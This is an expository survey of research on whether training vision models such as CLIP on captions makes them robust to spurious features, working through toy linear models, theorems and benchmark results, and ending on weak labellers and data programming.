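The main example is a cow on grass. The core feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for other animals. Its variance within each class is set to 1 because cows look very different from one another. Grass is +1 when present and −1 when absent, with almost no variance, and it goes with the cow class in 95 per cent of training pictures. The description "a photo of a cow" has a core value of 1 and a grass value of 0, because a cow need not stand on grass.

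If captions describe each animal in full, the weight on the core feature is the average of its square, 1 + 1 = 2, and the weight on grass is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If captions contain only the class name, every cow has the same caption, and the weight on the core feature drops to 1 while the weight on grass stays at 0.9.

Consider a cow on a beach that doesn't look much like a typical cow, with a core value of 0.5 and a grass value of −1. With full captions, it scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "cow", which is right. With class names only, it scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is wrong. The same weights give these results for cows in general:

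| | Full captions | Class names only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on core feature and grass | 2 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.9 |
| Core value that a beach cow needs | above 0.45 | above 0.9 |
| Accuracy for cows on beaches | 71% | 54% |
| Accuracy for cows on grass | 93% | 97% |
| Accuracy for the training mixture | 92% | 95% |

The model trained on class names relies more on grass but does better on the training mixture, so scoring both models on held-out pictures from that mixture would favour it.

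Xue and colleagues call this mechanism intra-class contrasting. Supervised learning treats the differences between cows as noise, because all cows have the same label. A least-squares fit to correct labels on this data gives the core feature a weight of 0.16 and grass a weight of 0.76. Contrastive training can use the differences between cows to match each cow to its own caption, but only if the captions mention them. Describing the exact shade of the grass makes almost no difference in the model.

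The proof depends heavily on the model's assumption that cows vary only in how much they have of a single quantity. In a linear model, coat colour would be a separate feature, so describing it in a caption like "brown cow" would add nothing to the weight on cow shape. A real network might still learn more about cow shape from such a caption, because it has to find the cow before it can identify its coat colour, but the proof doesn't cover that.

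### Learning about trees from pictures of wolves

Captions for images of one class can also correct a mistake about another. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, the labels give a supervised learner no evidence to separate trees from greenness. A picture of a wolf might have a bare tree in the background, which a caption might mention but the label "wolf" does not. Xue and colleagues call this inter-class feature sharing.

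In their second model, there are *m* pairs of classes, and each pair has its own core feature and its own spurious feature. The spurious feature is α times as strong as the core feature and always agrees with it in training. Both also appear in the background of every other class, at a fraction β of their usual strength, and there they vary independently. The learned weights are

core feature: (1 + (*m* − 1)β²) / *m*, spurious feature: α / *m*.

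Each of the other classes adds β² to the numerator of the first fraction, because trees in the background still correlate with captions that mention trees. These classes add nothing to the numerator of the second, because background trees are green no more often than chance.

When β = 1/3 and the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, zero-shot accuracy under distribution shift reaches 100 per cent once there are more than 64 pairs of classes. When the spurious feature is ten times as strong, reaching 100 per cent takes more than 1,792 pairs, and supervised learning gets at most 60 per cent.

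These figures assume that captions mention everything in the picture. Suppose instead that captions always name the main subject and mention each of the other features with probability π. With 127 pairs of classes and a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature, accuracy is 100 per cent when π is above one half and at most 50 per cent when it is below. The jump is abrupt because the features in this model take only a few fixed values.

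In this second model, captions that are bare labels have a π of zero, so they don't improve robustness no matter how many classes there are. In the cow model, however, training on class names alone still classifies 54 per cent of beach cows correctly, whereas supervised learning, under somewhat more extreme conditions, classifies at most a third correctly.

Web captions may fall well short of what this mechanism needs, since few captioners would mention a bare tree behind a wolf.

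Xue and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds, where the colour matched the class in 99.5 per cent of training pictures. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training when the captions identified the particular digit, but it lost much of that robustness when they gave only the class. Whether the captions named the exact shade of the background made little difference.

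They then trained small networks on top of frozen encoders with two collections of captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The contrastive models lost less accuracy on the altered pictures, but they started from a lower level, so the two kinds of model ended up about equally accurate there. Replacing the captions with labels made the contrastive models less robust. In models trained from scratch, removing comparisons between pictures of the same class also reduced robustness.

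### What the ideal representation leaves out

Cai and colleagues ask which attributes of a scene contrastive training captures when captions are incomplete or wrong. Selection bias determines which attributes the captions leave out, and perturbation bias determines which of the remaining attributes they sometimes get wrong at random. In their example, the caption of a picture of a large black cat describes a red cat. It omits the size and gets the colour wrong, so only the shape is reliable.

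Their theorem concerns a stand-in for the CLIP loss. This stand-in is the average distance between the embeddings of a picture and its caption, minus the average entropy of the two sets of embeddings. Entropy measures how spread out the embeddings are, and rewarding it stops the encoders from giving every input the same embedding. At the minimum of this loss, the embeddings depend only on the attributes that captions always include and never get wrong.

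When the loss is at its minimum, a picture and its caption have identical embeddings. The caption doesn't include the cat's size, so its embedding can't depend on size, and neither can the picture's. The colour word can't affect the embedding either, because captions with different colour words can go with the same picture, and they must all share its embedding.

Whether this is good depends on which attribute the captions omit. If captions name the animal but never the ground, the ideal image encoder ignores the grass and gives a cow on a beach the same embedding as a similar cow in a meadow. This helps with recognizing cows, but it removes the main feature needed to find grazing land. The encoder would also work poorly for a vet looking for lame cows, because captions rarely mention how a cow is standing.

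In a simulation with ten hidden attributes, Cai and colleagues left two out of the captions and added random noise to two more in 75 per cent of cases. They then trained simple models to predict each attribute from the image embeddings and measured the share of its variance that the models explained. When the attributes were independent, this share was at least 0.95 for the six attributes left intact and at most 0.01 for the other four. When the attributes were correlated, the share for those four was between 0.57 and 0.68.

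Those last figures could arise even if the encoder had discarded the unreliable attributes. If cows usually stand on grass, a program can predict "grass" from an embedding that encodes only the cow, and it will make the same prediction for a cow on a beach. This doesn't harm cow recognition, but it would matter to someone who left a sensitive attribute out of the captions and expected that to make it undetectable.

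Similar patterns appeared with 460,800 photographs of real objects. When the captions mentioned only colour, classifiers predicted colour almost perfectly from embeddings of two to four numbers, but did poorly on the omitted attributes. In the simulations, fuller captions improved prediction on familiar data, but when some attributes later shifted, classification was better if the captions had left those attributes out.

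Web captions have large gaps of this kind. In LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures and captions, the average colour term appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions, the average object term in 1.63 per cent, and the average term for a photo-editing effect, such as sepia, in 0.0118 per cent. Two models trained on the collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits, though emotions are also harder to see in a photograph.

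### Why the two theories disagree about grass

In the cow model of Xue and colleagues, grass keeps its weight of 0.9 even when the captions leave it out, because it still appears with the word "cow". In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, the same omission removes grass altogether. Much of the disagreement comes from the losses the two papers analyze in place of the real contrastive loss.

Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *When to Align, When to Predict*, analyse an alignment objective that pulls matched pairs together while requiring the numbers in each embedding to be uncorrelated and equally variable. This forces the encoders to allow for the correlation between cows and grass, which the simplified loss ignores. Applying both objectives to the same cow data gives the following weights on the core feature and grass:

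| What the captions describe | Simplified loss | Alignment with uncorrelated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The cow in full, and the grass | 2 and 0.9 | 0.84 and −0.76 |
| The cow in full, but not the grass | 2 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0 |
| The class name only | 1 and 0.9 | 0.17 and 0.83 |

Under the second objective, leaving out the grass does remove it, as the theorem predicts. Class names alone give the same ratio as the least-squares fit to labels, so bare labels bring no gain here. When captions describe both the cow and the grass, grass counts against a description that doesn't mention it, so the untypical cow now passes on the beach but fails in the meadow.

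In an experiment with linear encoders, Van Assel and colleagues found that a CLIP-style loss failed under nearly the same conditions as this objective. The right-hand column may therefore be the better guide to CLIP, though neither column describes a large nonlinear network.

The zero in the table also depends on a clear view of the cow. Cai and colleagues assume that the picture fully determines every attribute and that the encoder is flexible enough to recover them. Suppose instead that hedges and odd camera angles add noise with a variance of 1 to the network's measurement of the core feature. Grass then helps the network predict the caption's description of the cow, so the network gives grass about three quarters as much weight as the core feature, even if no caption mentions grass. Supervised networks have the same problem when the core feature is hard to see.

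The theorem has other limits:

- Its loss and the CLIP loss need not have the same minimum. An earlier version also promised that the reliable attributes could be recovered uniquely, but the current one promises this only locally, so two quite different scenes may share an embedding.
- It covers attributes that every caption omits. Real captioners mention the grass in one picture and not in the next.
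- It treats rare and frequent random errors alike. An attribute that captions get wrong once in a thousand times drops out of the ideal representation just as completely as one they usually get wrong. This follows from requiring perfect agreement between pictures and captions, and a real training run would surely keep an attribute that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The experiments used error rates of 75 and up to 90 per cent, where dropping the attribute is much more plausible.

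### When captioners make the same mistake

The theorem also requires the errors to be random. Suppose tourists regularly caption water buffalo as cows. The mistake follows from what is in the picture, so both encoders can reproduce it and still agree perfectly. The ideal representation would therefore keep the attribute, but as the tourists' category of "cow", which includes buffalo.

Even a few such errors can change the weight given to grass. Suppose the captions in the cow model contain only class names, and in half of the pictures captioners judge the animal by the ground, like the hurried labeller in the previous section. Only 2.5 per cent of the captions are then wrong, but grass and the core feature both get a weight of 0.95 in the simplified loss. Under the alignment objective that allows for correlations, the same errors raise the weight on grass from about five times that of the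 core feature to eleven times. Random errors at the same rate would change no prediction.

Comparing each picture with other pictures' captions doesn't correct such errors. Van Assel and colleagues generated matched pairs with three useful shared features, plus irrelevant "nuisance" features in each half. They gradually increased the correlation between the two halves' nuisance features, and a linear CLIP-style model lost the useful features when it reached about 0.88. Training against the mismatched pairs in a batch makes the model ignore whatever all the examples have in common, but not a nuisance that differs from pair to pair and matches within each pair, because it helps identify the right match. The experiment didn't involve caption errors, but a captioner's consistent mistake has the same structure.

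The same failure occurred in nonlinear networks trained on pairs of pictures from two virtual cameras, where shape was the useful feature and position was the nuisance. When the object's position matched exactly in the two views, networks trained with alignment learned position and recognised shape poorly.

Training a model to predict one half of the pair from the other avoids some of these failures but has its own. In the linear experiment, prediction failed at a nuisance correlation of only 0.14, because nuisance features made up most of the variation in the prediction target. On real captioned photographs, predicting the caption from the picture beat alignment by about 10 percentage points when the pictures were clean, but this advantage disappeared as the distortion increased. That comparison used one training run per condition and an alignment loss other than CLIP's. Training a model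 to predict captions also rewards it for predicting the captioners' habitual mistakes.

Another option is to collect several captions for each picture. In *Text as Partial Constraint*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that existing CLIP-style models retrieved pictures less reliably when the pictures' captions differed more. Confident retrieval errors were concentrated where a picture's embedding matched the part of a caption that the picture's other captions didn't share. Ordinary CLIP fine-tuning increased this matching from about 0.049 to 0.071 on the researchers' measure.

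Their method averages the embeddings of a picture's captions, trains the image encoder to match the average, and penalises the encoder for matching anything specific to one caption. It lowered the measure to about 0.040 and reached 81.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.6 per cent when single captions replaced the average. The benefit levelled off at four or five captions per picture.

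Yu and colleagues prove that averaging *K* captions reduces the error roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, assuming the captions' deviations from the truth average out to zero. This assumption is reasonable for one person's slip or odd choice of detail, but if all five captioners call the buffalo a cow, the average keeps the mistake. The method also lowers the temperature when captions agree, because agreement is taken as a sign of reliability. It would therefore train the encoder to match the shared mistake more confidently than a correct description on which captioners disagree.

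## What caption-trained models have learned

Theories of contrastive training conflict on whether captions lead a model to discard information about the grass or keep it. Since 2021, researchers have been able to test this on large trained models, and the results are also mixed.

For the first CLIP models, OpenAI searched public web sources for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 captioned pictures for each. This produced 400 million pairs. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs ResNet-50 was trained on.

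CLIP also lost less accuracy than most networks trained on ImageNet when the test pictures changed. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points on it, while the CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP had a similar advantage on sketches, on paintings and other artwork, and on everyday objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds.

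A more accurate classifier usually does better on both the old and the new pictures, so researchers compare models by their effective robustness. They fit a curve *β* to many ImageNet-trained networks, which predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the ordinary ones. Effective robustness is then

*ρ* = accuracy on the new pictures − *β*(accuracy on the ordinary pictures).

Suppose ImageNet-trained networks that score 75 per cent on the ordinary test score 63 per cent on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that also scores 75 per cent on the ordinary test but 69 per cent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. Adding more training pictures of the same kind raises accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same, so the size of CLIP's training set can't by itself explain its advantage.

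### Written names

Also in 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual units in CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". It therefore responded to the same concept across different media, as a representation of a holistic concept must. Neuroscientists had reported cells that respond in a similar way in the human brain in 2005.

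Text in a picture also caused errors. When researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence.

Contrastive training probably encourages this mistake. Web pictures of products, shop fronts and book covers often contain a name that the caption repeats, and CLIP had to pick each picture's caption out of a batch of 32,768. A legible name can narrow that choice more than the object's shape does. Reading text is therefore important for matching captions, even though the label on the apple is a spurious feature for classifying fruit.

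Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched systematically for unexpected cues. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal representation of a picture as a combination of a few components out of 30,000. Many of the components correspond to something recognisable. They estimated how much a component contributes to the match between a picture and a class name by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the match score changes with that activation. They recorded the usual contributions on training pictures of each class, then looked at pictures of other things that CLIP confidently matched to the class name. If a component's contribution there was more than three standard deviations above its average, they flagged it as a possible unexpected cue.

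They inspected the suspected failures by hand and confirmed over 220, which involved written text in the picture, spurious correlations between things in pictures, ambiguous names such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or compound names such as "Egyptian cat". The search was designed to find failures, so the count can't be used to estimate an error rate. Larger CLIP models did better on the resulting test. Adding "an image of" to the class name helped with written text but helped less with ambiguous names.

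Only models that classify by text make these errors over names. The shared name "crane" can't lead a network trained on labels to confuse the bird with the machine, because each has its own label number.

### The same pictures with captions and with labels

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its pictures, captions, loss and size, any of which might have made it more robust. To separate these factors, Fang and colleagues used the many ImageNet photographs that come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of these photographs. One labelled "payphone" in ImageNet was titled "A Phone Call at Night".

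They then trained the same image network on these photographs twice, once with the captions and once with the labels. The caption-trained network reached 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7 per cent. Both had about the effective robustness expected of an ImageNet network, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

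Their other main experiment used 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP training produces robust models. They first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on labels they got by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. Only 11 per cent of the captions named exactly one class. The network still reached 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP. They also tried more than a hundred wordings of the class descriptions, and several image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet. Neither made much difference to effective robustness.

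They concluded that the diversity of the pictures was almost entirely responsible. Captions help indirectly by letting people assemble a varied collection without paying anyone to label it.

The YFCC experiment shows that a robust model doesn't need a text encoder, and the ImageNet experiment shows that training with captions doesn't always produce a robust model. Neither experiment rules out a benefit from better captions. The proofs by Xue and colleagues require captions that distinguish members of a class from one another, and "A Phone Call at Night" is too general for that because it could describe almost any payphone after dark.

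Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, tested the effect of the loss separately from that of the data. They trained some networks contrastively on captions and others on labels found by searching the same captions for class names. On two collections of web pictures, LAION and CC-12M, the label-trained networks were sometimes more robust than the contrastive ones, but on YFCC they were always less robust. So neither loss produces more robust networks in general, and a result from one collection may not hold on another.

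The low accuracies in these experiments limit what they show, because trends among weak models may not hold among strong ones. Feuer and colleagues therefore built a smaller task with 100 classes and many hand-labelled pictures. On 713,000 pictures, a network trained on labels, most of them taken from captions, got 83.3 per cent on the ordinary test and an average of 54.6 per cent on the shifted ones. A contrastive model trained on the same pictures got 53.0 and 29.6 per cent. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, got 90.0 and 70.7 per cent. Training on labels gives higher accuracy for a given number of pictures, but far more pictures have captions.

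They also blanked out every word that didn't name a class in the captions of 124,000 pictures. The contrastive model's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 47.6 per cent, and its average on the shifted sets from 21.7 to 17.7 per cent. The two figures fell almost in proportion, so the extra words seem to have improved recognition in general without adding any particular robustness. Adding about 2.2 million captioned pictures, mostly of other classes, raised the contrastive model's accuracy to 66.8 per cent, while adding the same pictures with labels lowered the label-trained network's accuracy from 80.1 to 55.3 per cent. This fits the idea that captions on pictures of wolves can teach a model about trees.

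Label errors mattered in these experiments as well. A network trained on labels from a CLIP model, which were 90 per cent correct, reached 77.8 per cent accuracy. Labels from caption searches were 89 per cent correct, but the network trained on them reached only 71.4 per cent, even after the team controlled for the number of pictures. One would expect this gap if the errors in one set follow features of the pictures more closely than the errors in the other.

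### When captions add something to the pictures

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared training with and without captions. They trained CLIP, which uses captions, and SimCLR, which uses only images, on the same pictures with the same image network, random crops and colour changes. Then they froze the networks and measured how well a linear classifier could use their embeddings for 12 other recognition tasks. This tests whether a representation is useful for new tasks, which is related to robustness but not the same thing.

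Trained on about 120,000 COCO pictures, captioned by paid writers following detailed instructions, CLIP averaged 57.5 per cent and SimCLR 56.0. Choosing one of each picture's five captions at random each time raised CLIP to 61.3 per cent. On 100,000 Flickr pictures with their original text, CLIP averaged only 34.7 per cent and SimCLR 55.5. The text caused CLIP's low score, since replacing it with machine-written descriptions of the same pictures raised CLIP to 54.8 per cent, or 58.8 with five descriptions per picture. Flickr captions helped only in collections of more than about 500,000 pictures.

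To find out what makes a caption useful, Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial ones from COCO's object labels. Captions that listed every object, always with the same word for each, gave an average of 59.2 per cent. Captioners on the web leave out objects and vary their words. Leaving out some objects lowered the average to 57.7 per cent, and doing both lowered it to 56.6.

Web collections also contain far more pictures of some things than of others, and CLIP is less affected by this imbalance than a label-trained classifier is. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, traced part of the advantage to the way CLIP forms its batches. A classifier with 1,000 classes compares every picture with all 1,000, so the common classes compete with the rare ones at every step. A batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet pictures includes only about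 600 classes. When they made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, it became about as resistant to imbalance as a CLIP model trained on bare class names. A subset of around 100 worked best.

That part of CLIP's advantage therefore does not come from language. But CLIP improved further when the captions were more descriptive, and when pictures with the same label differed more from one another. Pictures of things outside the test classes also helped CLIP, but the label-trained classifier could not use them because it had no labels for them. Wen and colleagues measured how closely a model's accuracy on each class followed the number of training examples of that class, so their results are only weak evidence about how models classify cows on beaches.

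### Which kinds of variety help

"Diverse pictures" is a vague explanation, since pictures can differ in subject, background, style and more. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the medium and the subject separately. They started with captioned photographs of every class and added clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles or sketches, keeping the size of the training set about the same. They held sketches of certain classes out of training, then tested whether the model recognised them.

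| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2% |
| Sketches of things outside the test | 27.1% |
| All the other media, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All the other media, and sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1% |
| All the other media, and sketches of things outside the test | 36.9% |
| All media, including sketches of the held-out classes | 44.3% |

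Training on paintings and clip art helped the model recognise sketches even when it had never seen one. Adding sketches of some test classes made it slightly worse at recognising sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. If every training sketch shows a cat, then pencil lines predict "cat", and the model is more likely to call a sketched dog a cat. Sketches of things outside the test cause no such confusion, and they helped whether or not the training data also included sketches of test classes.

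Variety removes a spurious feature when that feature is paired with many different answers, but partial variety can create a new correlation. The models still failed on doodles after training on all the other media, and they shared few internal features between doodles and other pictures.

The same experiments partly support Fang and colleagues in the dispute about captions. Label-trained classifiers also became more robust as the media became more varied, but CLIP remained more robust throughout. Kempf and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which restricting CLIP's training images to natural photographs reduced its robustness to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. CLIP's advantage seems to come mainly from the images, with captions adding a modest amount.

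Several CLIP models found the right pictures for captions combining familiar objects that had never appeared together in training about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched the models' training data for every combination of objects in two standard test sets. They found that between 17 and 44 per cent of the test captions contained new combinations.

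The models' success rate on a pair of objects depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. An object with a million training pictures and one with a hundred have a geometric mean of 10,000, so the pair should be about as easy as two objects with 10,000 pictures each. A rare object therefore makes a pair harder even when the other object is common. This is good evidence that CLIP can learn an object separately from the things it usually appears with, at least when the object is frequent enough in the training data.

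### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed the altered ImageNet sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. One set contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, sorted each species' photographs by background, and kept the species for which one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. CounterAnimal has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones.

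The most often quoted figures are for a single class, polar bears, which the model identified with 97.62 per cent accuracy on snow, the easier background, and 70.91 per cent on grass, the harder one. Over the whole test, the same model's accuracy fell from 67.13 per cent on the easier backgrounds to 36.95 per cent on the harder ones. Vultures were among the worst cases, with 88 per cent accuracy against the sky and 42 per cent in trees.

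Networks trained on ImageNet labels mostly lost less accuracy, but they were also more accurate to begin with. It is fairer to compare models that do about equally well on the easier backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M captions | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
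| VGG-11 | ImageNet labels | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captions | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, strictly filtered captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

In these pairs, the ImageNet networks' advantage ranges from slightly below zero to about 5 points, on a test whose photographs were chosen because CLIP failed on them. Wang and colleagues report that the ImageNet models stay ahead after adjusting for accuracy. The comparison is still too lopsided to show that captions make background reliance worse, but it does show that training on 400 million captioned pictures, or even two billion, didn't remove that reliance.

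More data of the same kind hardly helped. Moving from 400 million to two billion LAION pictures reduced the loss from 20.9 to 20.0 points for one network and from 17.6 to 16.0 for a larger one. Increasing the network's size helped more, and the largest network trained on the two billion pictures lost 10.6 points. Stricter filtering also helped.

Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can fail badly in the kind of linear model that Xue and colleagues used to explain its robustness, if the background is strong enough. When the core feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1 within each class, and the background almost always agrees with the class and is at least 1.5 times as strong, the model misclassifies at least half of the pictures whose background disagrees with their class.

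They then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour 80 per cent of the time. The contrastive loss made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the colour. But those captions gave only the class and the colour, so they lacked the detail about differences between objects of the same class that Xue and colleagues expect to help.

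The way people use a trained CLIP model can also introduce reliance on spurious features. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, classifying by text descriptions was more robust to spurious correlations than training a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. The embeddings from a version of CLIP for skin lesions already encoded redness, and a linear classifier trained on them learned from the new labels to treat reddish backgrounds as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. Training the classifier with random changes to the "red" component reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5.

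### Umbrellas, smiles and other companions

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for similar errors in chat models that accept images. Some of these models use CLIP's image encoder, but they are trained to produce text rather than to match embeddings, so their errors are only indirect evidence about contrastive training.

The team began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a spurious feature might explain, such as mistaking a sunny day for a rainy one because someone is holding an umbrella. For each question, an image generator then produced ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. The team kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present.

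The best of 15 models got 37.9 per cent of the original questions right, which is below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing. These questions were all ones that a strong model had already failed, so the result overstates the problem. The generated pictures give a better idea of it. On those with the spurious feature, the best model got 51.5 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

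Warning GPT-4o about spurious features in the prompt raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16 to 42 per cent. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated examples of some correlations raised its accuracy on other correlations from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 per cent. Umbrellas usually appear with rain, so a model that stops using them as a cue will make more mistakes on typical pictures.

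All of these methods need a question with a right answer, but an image search for the word "good" has none. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to audit such a search. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the things each description mentions. The method then compares how often each thing appears in the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection.

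The captioning model may itself be biased, but Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share *α* of the pictures that have it and a share *β* of those that don't, then on average

measured excess = (*α* − *β*) × true excess.

Suppose the captioner mentions 70 per cent of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10 per cent of other faces. If smiles are 20 percentage points more common in the top results than in the rest, the captions will show a difference of only 12 points. This assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on both groups. If the search engine ranks sharp close-ups higher, and smiles are easier to see in them, the method could show a preference for smiles that doesn't exist.

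When the AIMv2 model searched a collection of face photographs for the word "good", it returned too many smiling faces. For the word "person", it over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling faces by 12.3, while a large CLIP model under-represented smiling faces by 8.7. In a repeat of the search on another collection, 14 of 15 associations kept their direction, though some almost vanished; the exception was the CLIP model's under-representation of smiling faces. Most of these associations therefore come from the models rather than from one set of test photographs, but they differ from model to model.

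### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same shapes and colours as a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere, so a model has to bind each colour to its object to tell them apart. CLIP's success with new combinations of objects doesn't show that it can do this. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a simple search engine could find pictures of one object and then filter them for the other, without considering how the two are related.

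In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Martha Lewis and colleagues tested binding directly. CLIP could combine a colour and a shape when the picture had one object, but its performance dropped sharply when there were two and it had to work out which colour went with which shape. The contrastive loss does little to train this ability, because a random batch of web pictures hardly ever includes another caption that combines the same words differently. A list of the things in the picture is therefore usually enough to find the right caption.

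In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Darina Koishigarina and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings each record which colour goes with which object. The information is lost when CLIP compares the two embeddings by the angle between them. Applying one learned linear transformation to the text embeddings before the comparison made the model much better at binding, so the two encoders had apparently recorded the same facts in misaligned ways.

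A model that gives a wrong zero-shot answer may still have learned the distinction, but in a form that the comparison can't use.

### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Researchers can also examine a learned concept by comparing which images a model represents as similar with which images people consider similar. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) used experiments in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The network's odd one out is the picture that remains after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. Given a cow on grass, a cow on a beach and an empty meadow, a network that relies on grass would pick the cow on the beach as the odd one out.

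The training data and objective strongly affected how often networks agreed with people, while network size and design had almost no effect. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections agreed with people more than those trained on ImageNet alone, but the study did not isolate the effect of captions. Networks matched human judgements well for some categories, such as animals and food, but not for others, such as sport and royalty. A linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements also improved agreement on two others, so the networks' representations already contained some of the structure that people use, but with too little weight.

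Agreement with people is a limited test of whether a model has learned holistic concepts. People also associate polar bears with snow, so a model could agree with them about most sets of three pictures while relying on the snow. The test would be more useful with pictures chosen to separate animals from their usual surroundings.

### Which spurious features captions removed and which they added

The clearest effect of caption training was to remove models' dependence on the medium of an image. A classifier that has seen only photographs can rely on texture and lighting that a sketch doesn't have. Web captions use the word "dog" for photographs, cartoons and paintings alike, so those cues no longer predict the word. Most of this improvement comes from the pictures, which captions made easy to collect, though descriptive captions probably added some robustness too.

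Training on captions did much less to reduce models' reliance on backgrounds. The web has millions of images of polar bears in different poses, but nearly all of them show the bears on snow or ice. Collecting more images from the web doesn't remove this correlation unless someone filters the data or looks for the exceptions.

Training on text also added errors that an ordinary ImageNet classifier had little reason to make, and these reflect how people on the web write about pictures. A model can misidentify an apple because of a written label on it, or match a picture of a building site to the bird name "crane". It also associates words like "good", which would not appear in a list of animals and objects, with the kinds of faces that tended to accompany them in the training data.

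## Learning from weak labellers

Fang and colleagues labelled Flickr pictures by searching their captions for class names. A search like this is a weak labeller, which is easy to run but often wrong. Its mistakes matter less if there are other labellers to compare it with, or if a model trained on its labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves.

### Rough rules that vote

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to build a training set without labelling any of it by hand. Users write short programs, each of which labels some of the examples and abstains on the rest. One task is to decide whether a sentence says that a gene causes a disease. One program for this task looks the pair up in a database, which is fairly reliable but covers few sentences. Another uses a rough heuristic that covers many more sentences but makes more mistakes.

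Voting helps if the rules make their mistakes independently. Three independent voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a correct majority with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

A weighted vote does better than a simple majority when some voters are more accurate than others. The ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds that a voter is right, so one voter who is right 90 per cent of the time counts for more than five who are right 60 per cent of the time. But working out the weights seems to require the correct labels, which nobody has.

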